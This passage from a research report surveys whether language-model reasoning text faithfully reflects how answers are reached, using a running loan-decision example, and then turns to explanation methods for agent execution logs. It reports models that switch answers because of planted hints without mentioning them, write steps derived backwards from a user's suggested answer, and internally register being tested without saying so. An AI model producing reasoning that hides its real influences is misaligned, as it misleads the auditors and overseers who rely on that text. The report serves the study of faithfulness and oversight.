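In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) accept that the text is useful but object to treating it as thought. Models learn from human writing, so they produce phrases such as "wait a minute" and "aha". A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when a model writes it, the only difference to the model's next step is one more token in the input. They think that any match between the text and the model's process may be accidental and that users should not rely on it, though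 they don't claim that such text can never be interpretable.

They also use "derivational trace" as a neutral name for intermediate tokens from any source, whether or not those tokens record how the answer was produced. This report uses the term in a stricter sense, and the experiments have to determine whether reasoning text is a derivational trace in that sense.

### Correct paths after irrelevant traces

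Dozens of pages of ordinary English are hard to check for validity. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on a task where a program can check every step. Each model receives a maze on a 30-by-30 grid and has to find a path from a start cell to a goal cell.

For the reasoning text, they used the log of a standard search algorithm called A\*. The algorithm keeps an open list of cells to explore and gives each cell *n* the score

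*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the number of steps from the start and *h*(*n*) is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score off the list, "closes" it, and adds that cell's free neighbours. The log has a line for each cell that A\* adds or closes, with its coordinates and both distances. This is a genuine derivational trace of the algorithm's run.

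Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 500,000 mazes, each with its A\* log and the correct path. They then wrote a checker that replays the log a model produces for a new maze. It rejects the log if, for example, the model adds a wall cell, closes a cell that was not on the open list, or gives a final path that does not match the log.

For a second set of models, they swapped the logs between mazes. Each training example now had a maze, the correct path through it, and the log of a search through some other maze. A third kind of model learned from mazes and paths alone. The table shows the results on new mazes of the type each model had trained on:

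| Type of maze | Log in training | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | none | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | the maze's own | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | another maze's | 83.3% | 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | the maze's own | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | another maze's | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on swapped logs never produced a valid log with a correct path, yet they found more correct paths than the models trained on the right logs. They also did better on most types of maze they had not seen in training. On cave-like mazes, for example, models trained on mazes with randomly placed walls scored 95.4 per cent with swapped logs and 62.1 per cent with the right ones.

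A model trained on swapped logs must therefore find the path by some calculation that its log does not describe. This is like the bank that decides with a statistical model and then runs the five rules to produce a record for the file, except that here the record is also wrong. The model still needs to write something besides the path, since models that wrote only the path mostly failed.

Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the training data matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell and then recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100 per cent.

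Further training can also make a model more accurate while reducing the share of its correct answers that come with valid logs. Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded correct paths using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. In the model trained on randomly placed walls and the right logs, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct answers with valid logs fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. That share rose slightly in the model trained on mazes without loops, so the decline is not inevitable.

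These models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, though Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from fine-tuning the much larger Qwen3-8B. The experiments show that text can be useful without being valid. They are weaker evidence about the model trained on correct logs, which nearly always produced a valid log when it solved a maze of the type it was trained on. To find out whether that model's path depends on its log, one would have to alter the log and see whether the path changes.

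The length of the text is also an unreliable guide to the process. For a model trained on mazes without loops, the length of its log had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the A\* log on new mazes of the same type. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the correlation was 0.02. This matters in cognitive science, where some researchers want to compare the length of reasoning text with the time people take to respond. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call the approach promising but warn that the text may reflect stylistic conventions or justify an answer the model had already reached.

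### When the answer stops changing

If a model would give the same answer before writing any reasoning, the reasoning text cannot have changed that answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* by interrupting models after every sentence of reasoning. They inserted the marker that ends the reasoning text, followed by the opening words of an answer, so the model had to answer at once.

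For a text of *n* sentences, this produces a series of answers *A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, where *A*₀ is the answer without any reasoning text. The last change comes at

*t*\* = the largest *i* for which *A*ᵢ ≠ *A*ᵢ₊₁.

Nothing the model writes after that change alters its answer. If all the answers are the same, the whole text had no effect on the answer by this measure.

Across four kinds of task, the answers of the model Qwen3-4B changed in only 32 per cent of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. But the overall figure conceals large differences between tasks. The next table shows how often the answer never changed, ignoring changes that the model reversed within a few sentences:

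| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 73.1% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 80.2% | 97.3% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 23.5% | 37.5% | 14.6% |

When one of these models writes a paragraph about which tool to use, the paragraph almost never affects its choice. On mathematics problems, the model's answer usually changes as it writes, as one would expect if it were working out the answer in the text.

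The reasoning text can be accurate even if the answer stays the same when the model is forced to answer early. The bank's model might answer "refuse" immediately because it has already processed the debt ratio, and then write an accurate account of that. The text would correctly explain the decision, but the model would not have derived the decision by writing it, and forced answers alone can't distinguish such a text from a rationalisation. An early guess among four options will also sometimes match the final answer by chance.

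Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps in another way. They let the model continue from the same point 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. If *V*(*s*) is the probability of reaching that answer from the text so far, *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the probability once the model has added step *a*, then the importance of the step is

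*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this step did not change the probability. Later it wrote, in almost the same words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This second step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were fairly rare, though almost every text about problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, had at least one. Texts about easier problems had fewer, presumably because the model would have reached the answer anyway.

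This measure can assign zero importance to a step the model needs. If the model would write the step in all 50 continuations anyway, adding it changes nothing. The sentence that calculates the loan applicant's debt ratio is probably such a step. The refusal also has two sufficient grounds, so most continuations will end in "refuse" whichever ground the model mentions. A high score is therefore good evidence that the answer depended on a step, but a score of zero doesn't settle whether it did.

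### Tests with a planted hint

The measurements so far concern steps the model wrote down, but its reasoning text can also omit something that influenced the answer. To detect such omissions, researchers introduce an influence themselves and check whether the model mentions it.

In the loan example, the bank could use the second applicant, whose debts take 30 per cent of their income and who has missed one payment. The model applies the rules and approves the loan. The bank then runs the model again with a sentence added saying that a senior credit officer expects a refusal. Suppose the model now refuses, and its text discusses the burden of the debts without mentioning the officer. The added sentence changed the decision, so the text omits the most important part of the explanation.

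Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a test of this kind on twelve open models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One type attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, for instance, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in the hint. Young then used two methods to count how often the reasoning text acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text relied on the hint. The other counted any text with certain key phrases as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

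| Model | Key phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
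| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The choice of method matters a great deal, since Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one and seventh by the other. One reason may be that a text can contain a key phrase without relying on the hint, for example if the model mentions the professor only to disagree.

Results for DeepSeek-R1 look even less stable when other studies are included. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the model described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that reported 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, which may have made models more likely to mention them. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how the hints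 were worded and how faithfulness was judged.

Comparisons within one study are more informative. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model not trained for reasoning described the cue only 7 per cent of the time, far less than DeepSeek-R1. In Young's test, judged by Claude Sonnet 4, models acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, but hints about their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) extends such tests to cues about preferences, and its title gives the main result.

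The answer a user sees is a much worse record than the reasoning text. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts in Young's study mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A bank that kept only the final answers would lose most of the evidence that the credit officer's opinion had influenced the decision.

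Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave an argument each time. The two arguments cannot both be sound, and at least one of the answers probably came from something other than the facts cited, such as a tendency to say yes.

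How much an omission counts against a text is debatable. One reply to the hint tests, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argues that a text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The credit officer's opinion might, for example, lead the model to look harder for problems in the application, find one, and refuse because of it. In terms of the four premises behind the argument for traces, the record would be incomplete, but its steps would be causes of the decision. An applicant who wanted to contest the refusal would still need to know about the officer's opinion.

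### Problems that need written steps

The case for treating reasoning text as a derivational trace is strongest for problems that a model cannot solve without writing. Most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and they use the intermediate results they write down. Likewise, if a model cannot fit a calculation into the processing it does for a single token, it has to pass the intermediate results through the text. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

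However, showing that a model needs to write out steps is not enough. The maze models also needed their logs, but did just as well with irrelevant ones. The argument requires evidence that the *content* of the steps matters, and there is some for difficult mathematics. In the experiments by Datta and colleagues, answers to numerical problems usually changed as the text grew. The correction to point A in the geometry problem made the final answer far more likely, while a vaguer sentence of the same kind had no effect.

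Researchers can also insert a mistake in a reasoning step and see whether the answer changes, or alter the model so that it loses the knowledge behind a step. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that tests on the text and tests on the model's knowledge give related but different results. It also warns that training a model to do well on one such test may not improve its results on another.

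Not every mistake in the text should change the loan decision. If an auditor changes the ratio in the model's text from 0.5 to 0.3 and lets the model continue, the decision should still be to refuse, because of the missed payments. The auditor therefore has to look at the next step. If the model goes on to R2, its route depends on the ratio in the text. If it still writes "the burden is high", the ratio in the text did not affect that step.

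This case for reasoning text may weaken as models improve, since a problem that needs written steps today may not need them next year. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), written for a research team at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Current models can easily make a lending decision with five rules without writing any text, so the argument from necessity gives the bank very little reason to treat the reasoning text as a derivational trace.

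### Letting a program carry out the steps

Having another program execute the written steps is a more reliable way to make an answer depend on them. Young traces this idea to Faithful CoT, a method Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023. The language model translates a question into a formal language, such as Python or the rule language Datalog, and an ordinary interpreter or solver then works out the answer. Logic-LM, which Pan and colleagues also published in 2023, translates problems into logic and returns the solver's error messages to the model so it can correct its translation.

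For the loan, the model might read an applicant's letter and produce three facts:

```
income(3000).
debt_payments(1500).
missed_payments(3).
```

The lending program then applies R1 and R3 and refuses the loan. The record of its run is a derivational trace in the full sense, because the program cannot reach the decision in any other way. An auditor can examine the record with HOW questions, replay or a provenance polynomial, just as if a clerk had typed in the figures.

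As with the simulated drone, the proof relies on correct facts, and the model could enter a yearly income as the monthly figure. No trace shows how the model got the three facts from the letter, but a person can check the facts against the letter, which is much easier than checking a whole decision.

The risk is greater if the model writes the rules as well as the facts. It could leave out R2 and R4, or even write a program that only prints "refuse". The interpreter would run that program correctly and produce a complete trace, but the trace would not explain the decision. The bank should write the rules itself and leave only the facts to the model.

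Young also points out that the method does not extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols. For example, a program can test whether debts exceed 40 per cent of income, but not whether an applicant's explanation for a missed payment is convincing. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly exclude from their criticism the commands a model sends to outside tools, which must have a definite meaning for the tools to carry them out.

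### Tracing the calculation inside the model

When no outside program carries out the steps, the real process is the calculation inside the model. At each layer, the model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. These are easy to record in full, but a person could not make sense of the record. With attribution graphs, Anthropic's researchers have tried to turn the activations into something closer to a derivational trace.

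*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a method for tracing how a language model produces an output. Researchers first train a substitute for parts of the network that reproduces their calculations using *features*, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "a number near 36". For a particular prompt, they then draw a graph of the active features, with arrows showing how much each feature contributes to later ones and to the output. They remove the weakest connections, then test the remaining graph by suppressing or activating features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The graph resembles the dependency graph of a truth maintenance system, but researchers have to reconstruct it from the network instead of reading it from a record.

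In their best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows two paths that run in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the result. It combines "about 36" with "about 60" and arrives at a sum somewhere near 92.
2. The other path deals only with the last digits. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, which gives a result ending in 5.
3. The two paths meet, and the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

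When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This explanation is valid and very plausible, but the graph contains no step that carries the 1. Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, Claude gave the usual explanation for such a result instead of reporting what had happened.

The example is limited because Claude gave its explanation *after* the answer, a detail that retellings often miss. The explanation was therefore not reasoning text and could not have influenced the sum. If Claude had written out the school method first, it might well have used the written 15 and the carried 1.

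Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also examined text that came before an answer. They asked Claude for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and told it that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, it had obtained the 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4, so the written steps reverse the order of the derivation. On a simpler problem involving the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did calculate the 0.8 it wrote down. The same model can therefore write faithful and false steps that look alike.

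Attribution graphs are far from a general solution, because the substitute they are built from only approximates the network. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts can take hours to analyse. Each graph covers the production of only one token, whereas a long reasoning text has thousands.

Newer methods aim to translate activations directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation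 as a test but its text did not mention this.

However, the training rewards descriptions for accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so a description could help the second copy rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which picks out the concepts represented at each layer. In their tests, it found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors did.

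*Would this change your answer?* tested whether interpretability tools made it easier to predict how changes to a prompt would affect Qwen3-8B's answers. It found no benefit, with or without reasoning text.

By December 2026, Anthropic's team had given up full explanation of a network as its main goal. Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and some of Anthropic's monitors for its models already build on this work. However, the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. In the loan example, such a tool might detect that the model's internal activity represented the missed payments while it wrote about the debts. This would be a valuable warning, but it would not give an auditor a list of steps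 to replay.

### What readers make of the text

Even if every step in a text affected the answer, readers would still have to work out which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether 80 people with university degrees could do this. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from reasoning texts about simple arithmetic problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the removed one. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to choose the one whose removal would change a given later sentence.

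Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Nobody got more than half of the 50 questions right. Familiarity with AI, a scientific background and more time spent on a question all made no difference. Even when at least half the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 40 per cent of the time. Participants did better with texts by DeepSeek-R1 (37.8 per cent) than with texts by Qwen3-32B (20.9 per cent).

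The test can mark a natural answer wrong. In one example, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally connect it with the earlier sentence that gives this distance. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because when this sentence was removed, the model began its next one with "So first, maybe I should find". The model could still get the distance from the question, though. The results therefore show that people cannot predict how the model's text develops. They are weaker evidence that people misunderstand what its final answer depends on, especially for problems this easy.

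Language models are not much better at this kind of reading. When Du and colleagues asked models to identify the consequential steps in a text, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Training a model for the task helped considerably on texts that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on those that ended in a correct one. The text apparently does not contain all the information about which steps matter.

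Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what helps models with what people like to read. They trained four small models on different kinds of text about questions of timing, such as which events overlapped. Three of the four models answered most accurately after training on texts by DeepSeek-R1. They then had 100 people rate the texts, 25 for each kind. The DeepSeek-R1 texts scored lowest for being easy to follow, at about 3.5 out of 5. Short, correct derivations produced by an algorithm scored 4.8, and summaries of the DeepSeek-R1 texts scored about 4.5.

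Participants rated how well they *felt* they understood the texts, so the study measured something close to plausibility. A summary can score well because it leaves out the false starts, whether or not those affected the answer. This matters because, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users the original reasoning text. Users of OpenAI's models, for example, see a summary, and summarizing adds another step where the wording can depart from how the model reached its answer.

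Kambhampati and colleagues also report an experiment in which people judged answers they could not check themselves. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the reasoning text or a summary of it. Seeing either the text or the summary made people trust the answer more, whether it was right or wrong, so they accepted more wrong answers.

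## Explanations from the execution logs of agents

A language model that works as an agent calls tools, such as a database search or a calculator, and other software carries out each call and returns the result. That software can log every call as it happens, so this part of the record doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did.

How much an agent's execution log explains depends on how the agent makes its choices. Agents that follow rules written by their programmers can log each choice along with the conditions behind it. A language-model agent chooses inside the model, so its log shows only the actions that follow.

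### Agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans

In the "beliefs, desires and intentions" (BDI) design, programmers give an agent a set of facts it takes to be true, a set of goals, and a list of plans. Each plan has a goal, a condition for use, and a series of steps. When the agent takes on a goal, it collects the plans for that goal whose conditions are true and runs the first one. If that plan fails, it tries the next.

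The lending program could be written this way:

```
GOAL decide the application
  plan A   if debt payments / income > 0.4    -> refuse for debts
  plan B   if missed payments >= 2            -> refuse for history
  plan C   if neither condition holds         -> approve
```

Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, proposed using the structure of such programs to answer programmers' why-questions. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, then defined the answers formally. Suppose the agent carried out step *S* as part of plan *p*, which it had chosen at time *N*₀ to reach goal *g*. The explanation is

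why(*S*) = goal(*g*, *N*₀) ∧ selected(*p*, *N*₀) ∧ succeeded(*S*₁) ∧ … ∧ succeeded(*S*ₖ),

where *S*₁ to *S*ₖ are the steps that come before *S* in the plan. The agent selected *p* because its condition was true and because every plan listed before it either had a false condition or had already failed. The user can ask about any part of this answer in turn, and the questions end at the goal that the user gave the agent in the first place.

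For our refused applicant, the answer is that the agent had the goal of deciding the application and the debt ratio of 0.5 satisfied the condition of plan A. There is no earlier plan or step to mention.

Winikoff also defined answers to why-not questions, which ask why the agent did not take a step in one of its plans. There are three possible reasons: the plan's condition was false, the plan failed before it reached the step, or another plan succeeded first. The agent did not approve the loan because plan C's condition was false. Plan A succeeded first, so the agent did not refuse the loan on the basis of payment history.

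The second answer shows that plan B was also available, which the lending program's trace did not record. In Winikoff's version of the language, the agent checks the conditions of all the plans for a goal before it picks one, and it logs which plans were available. The bank can therefore tell the applicant that the missed payments would also have led to a refusal. Some BDI systems do not check every condition in advance, so their logs would have the same gap as the lending program's trace.

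Winikoff tried the method on a simulated robot that delivers coloured blocks in a given order. The robot tried to pick up a block while already holding another. The programmer asked why, and learned that the robot had selected a block-fetching plan whose condition was true. Three more questions led to the mistake. The condition required only that the robot was not holding the block it was about to fetch, when it should have required that it was not holding any block. Without such a tool, a programmer has to search backwards through the run for the point where the condition became true.

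### From programmers to users

A robot's users probably don't want every link in the chain, as a programmer might, so *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method for them. The system logs events such as the selection of a plan, the testing of a condition and each change to the agent's beliefs. Because an agent may switch between tasks, each entry also includes its task number, so that the system doesn't explain an action by a plan the agent selected for a different task.

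By default, an explanation goes back only as far as the reason for selecting the plan, and the user can click on parts of it to go further. A fixed dictionary turns program terms into English, so that "state(X)" becomes "the robot is in state X". Koeman and colleagues took explanations from a prototype that guides drones around oil rigs and showed them to its developers, who thought the explanations would be useful to drone operators. The researchers had not yet done a formal evaluation and left why-not questions for later.

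*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that repeat the same action or return to the same goal. Its rules derive three kinds of reason from the log (goals, beliefs and preferences) and attach a time to each reason. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot finds no garbage at time 1, moves on, and picks up garbage at time 2. The explanation for picking it up includes both that there was no garbage at time 1, which is why the robot moved on, and that there was some at time 2. Without the times, these reasons would contradict each other.

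The rules also require each action to appear in only one plan, or to have a different name in each. In the loan example, if plans A and B both contained an action called "refuse", the record of that action alone would not show which plan it came from.

Winikoff and colleagues translated the robot's log by hand into the format their explanation program reads, so the case study tests the rules but not the whole process from a running agent to an answer. Like earlier systems, the program cannot explain why plan A comes before plan B unless its developers recorded the reason.

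### Answers that depend on the alternative

The full list of reasons for an action can be long. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shortens it when the user asks why the agent did one thing instead of another, by keeping only the reasons relevant to that choice. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card and uses it to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a better coffee machine was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to buying some. If the user asks why it got its own card instead of borrowing one, the answer has only two parts: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

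The filter removes every reason that applies equally to both actions. Winikoff tested it on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. The contrastive explanations hardly grew further once the full explanations had more than about ten parts.

In a study, 104 participants saw either full explanations, contrastive explanations or no explanations of what a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone did. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none.

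When participants compared the explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. Winikoff suggests that a contrast works badly if the reader never considered the alternative. One explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, and so left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped.

Both versions came from the same model of the agent's goals and plans, so the extra trust does not mean the shorter versions were more faithful.

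### What a language-model agent leaves out of its log

Now suppose the bank gives the five lending rules to a language-model agent, along with tools for looking up applications and credit records. For our applicant, it produces this log:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up the application | income 3,000; debt payments 1,500 |
| 2 | look up the credit record | three missed payments |
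| 3 | calculate 1,500 / 3,000 | 0.5 |
| 4 | send the decision "refuse" | sent |

All four entries record what happened. They show that this agent, unlike the lending program, had looked up the missed payments before it refused the loan, but they don't show why it refused.

The two kinds of log therefore answer different questions:

| Question about the refusal | BDI agent | Language-model agent |
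|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do, and in what order? | Logged | Logged |
| What information did it have? | Its beliefs at the time | The messages and tool results it had received |
| What else could it have done? | The plans whose conditions were true | The other tools and answers open to it |
| Why did it choose to refuse? | The condition of the selected plan and the order of the plans | Not logged, apart from any reason the model wrote |
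| Which of the applicant's figures decided it? | The debt ratio | Not logged |

The log of a language-model agent can still be used to rule out explanations. If the agent had skipped step 2 and nothing else in its input mentioned the credit record, the missed payments could not have been its reason. The log also shows which information was wrong or missing when the agent decided, which may be all an applicant needs to contest the decision.

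Many agents also log reasoning text between their actions. This text explains the actions only as far as it is faithful, and experiments on its faithfulness have given mixed results.

### Turning a log into an explanation

An agent's log can run to hundreds of pages, so most people need somebody or something to summarise it. The obvious method is to give the whole log to a language model and ask for an explanation. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vittoria Vineis and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome propose a slower method that has the model do less of the work at once:

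1. **Normalise the log.** Different agents log in different formats, so the method first converts every log into a single sequence of steps. It sorts the contents into six types: the user's request, tool inputs, tool outputs, the agent's reflections, errors, and the final response.
2. **Split the goal into requirements.** A language model divides the user's request into small parts that can each be checked separately, such as a fact that the answer must contain or a format it must have.
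3. **Mark the status of each requirement.** For every step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treats as settled, judging by its next action. It also proposes which ones have supporting evidence, and must point to the entries in the log that provide it.
4. **Check the pointers.** An ordinary program discards any proposal that points to an entry that does not exist or is of the wrong type. The method can also check whether the entry really implies what it is supposed to support.
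5. **Compare behaviour with evidence.** Fixed rules give each requirement a label.
6. **Put the result into words.** A language model writes the explanation from this structured report, with instructions to mention nothing else.

The label depends on three yes-or-no values for each requirement: whether the agent treats it as settled, whether the agent's own earlier text or tool inputs support it (internal evidence), and whether a tool result supports it (external evidence). This gives eight combinations:

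| Treated as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Fully grounded |
| yes | yes | no | Self grounded |
| yes | no | yes | Externally grounded |
| no | no | no | Genuine gap |
| yes | no | no | Ungrounded |
| no | yes | no | Missed internal evidence |
| no | no | yes | Missed external evidence |
| no | yes | yes | Missed recognition |

In the first four rows, the agent's behaviour matches the evidence. The last four are mismatches.

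To see how a mismatch arises, suppose the bank asks the agent to decide the application and state the debt ratio and the number of missed payments. The agent looks up the application but not the credit record, then answers that it refuses the loan because the ratio is 0.5 and the applicant has missed three payments.

The ratio follows from the income and debt payments that the tool returned, so that requirement is "externally grounded". The final answer also relies on the number of missed payments, but no tool result or earlier text from the agent supports it, so the number is "ungrounded" under the rules. This label applies even though the applicant really has missed three payments, because it means only that the agent had no recorded basis for the number.

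If the agent had first written itself a note that the applicant had missed three payments, the label would change to "self grounded", which counts as a match, even though the number would have no better support than before. An auditor reviewing a lending decision should probably treat that label as a warning too.

The method also cannot recover a choice that the log does not record. In the four-step log, tool results support both the debt ratio and the missed payments. The report would show two well-supported facts followed by a refusal, and the bank would still not know which fact the agent acted on.

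### How accurate the explanations were

Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 logs from agents that answer questions using tools. The logs came from three agent designs. The first alternates between reasoning and using tools, the second plans, acts and then reflects on the result, and the logs for the third came from TRAIL, a public collection. The same small Gemini model wrote all the text, both for the new method and for the direct prompts used as a comparison.

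To measure accuracy, human annotators built the structured reports by hand from 32 of the logs. The method's reports scored 0.816 for agreement with the annotators' reports, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers asked the model to fill in the same report in one go, agreement was 0.061, and 74 per cent of its reports scored zero.

The difference is this large partly because the measure is very strict. A requirement counts as correct only if every detail is right, including its status, its label and the log entries given as evidence. The format also has many interlocking parts, which fixed rules can keep consistent much more easily than a model filling in everything at once. The human annotators used the same format, so comparing the method's output with their reconstructions tests whether it applied its own categories correctly, not whether these are the best categories for explaining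 an agent.

Another result from the study suggests that the figure of 0.061 understates the quality of the directly prompted reports. The researchers also used the final step of their method to write explanations from those reports, and human raters judged 27 of the 31 explanations to be at least partly faithful to the log.

Accuracy also varied with the agent. Agreement was 0.904 for the design that alternates between reasoning and using tools, 0.842 for the one that plans first, and 0.644 for the TRAIL logs. The TRAIL logs mostly contain the agent's internal reasoning and show no explicit calls to outside tools, which may partly explain their lower agreement.

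### Errors made in putting a log into words

The finished explanations are the most important comparison for ordinary users. Human raters judged 46 per cent of the explanations (about 12 of 26) unfaithful to the log when the model read the log and explained it directly, and none when the full method was used.

An explanation could fail this test by adding something that was not in the log, leaving out something relevant or changing the meaning of what happened. In the loan example, a model might write that the agent "found a high level of debt and then checked the credit record". The log contains both steps, but the agent checked the credit record before it calculated the ratio.

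Such errors are hard to notice without the log. The raters judged 73 per cent of the directly prompted explanations to be reasonably complete, so an explanation could seem complete and still misreport what the agent did. Many of these explanations were more plausible than faithful.

Direct prompting produced no usable explanation after 20 attempts in 99 of the 548 cases, while the full method never failed in this way. Some of these failures occurred because the log was too long for the model to read at once.

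The human evaluation used only 32 logs, and these came from just 12 questions because several agents had answered the same ones. Vineis and colleagues accounted for this in their statistics, and the difference in faithfulness was still clear. But all the tasks involved answering questions, and an agent that books flights or changes files may go wrong in ways the study did not cover.

The researchers also used another language model, Muse Spark, to judge explanations of many more logs. Of the directly prompted explanations that both people and the model had rated, people found 22 per cent satisfactory overall, and the model 83 per cent. When the model could compare an explanation with the structured report, however, it identified 14 of the 16 explanations that people had found unfaithful. It seems that a model can check statements against a good record fairly well, but easily overrates a well-written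 explanation.

Koeman and colleagues avoided these errors by translating log entries with a fixed dictionary, as MYCIN had done with its sentence templates. Such a dictionary is practical for a robot with a few dozen predicates, but it would be much harder to write for an agent that reads web pages, since nobody can list in advance everything that might appear in its log.

### Attribution and logs compared

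In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked whether feature attribution can explain agents as well as it explains simple models. They began with a program that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs. When they made small changes to the data, the ranking of the most important words stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for a small neural network doing the same task. These figures measure how stable the rankings are, and a stable ranking can still be misleading about the model.

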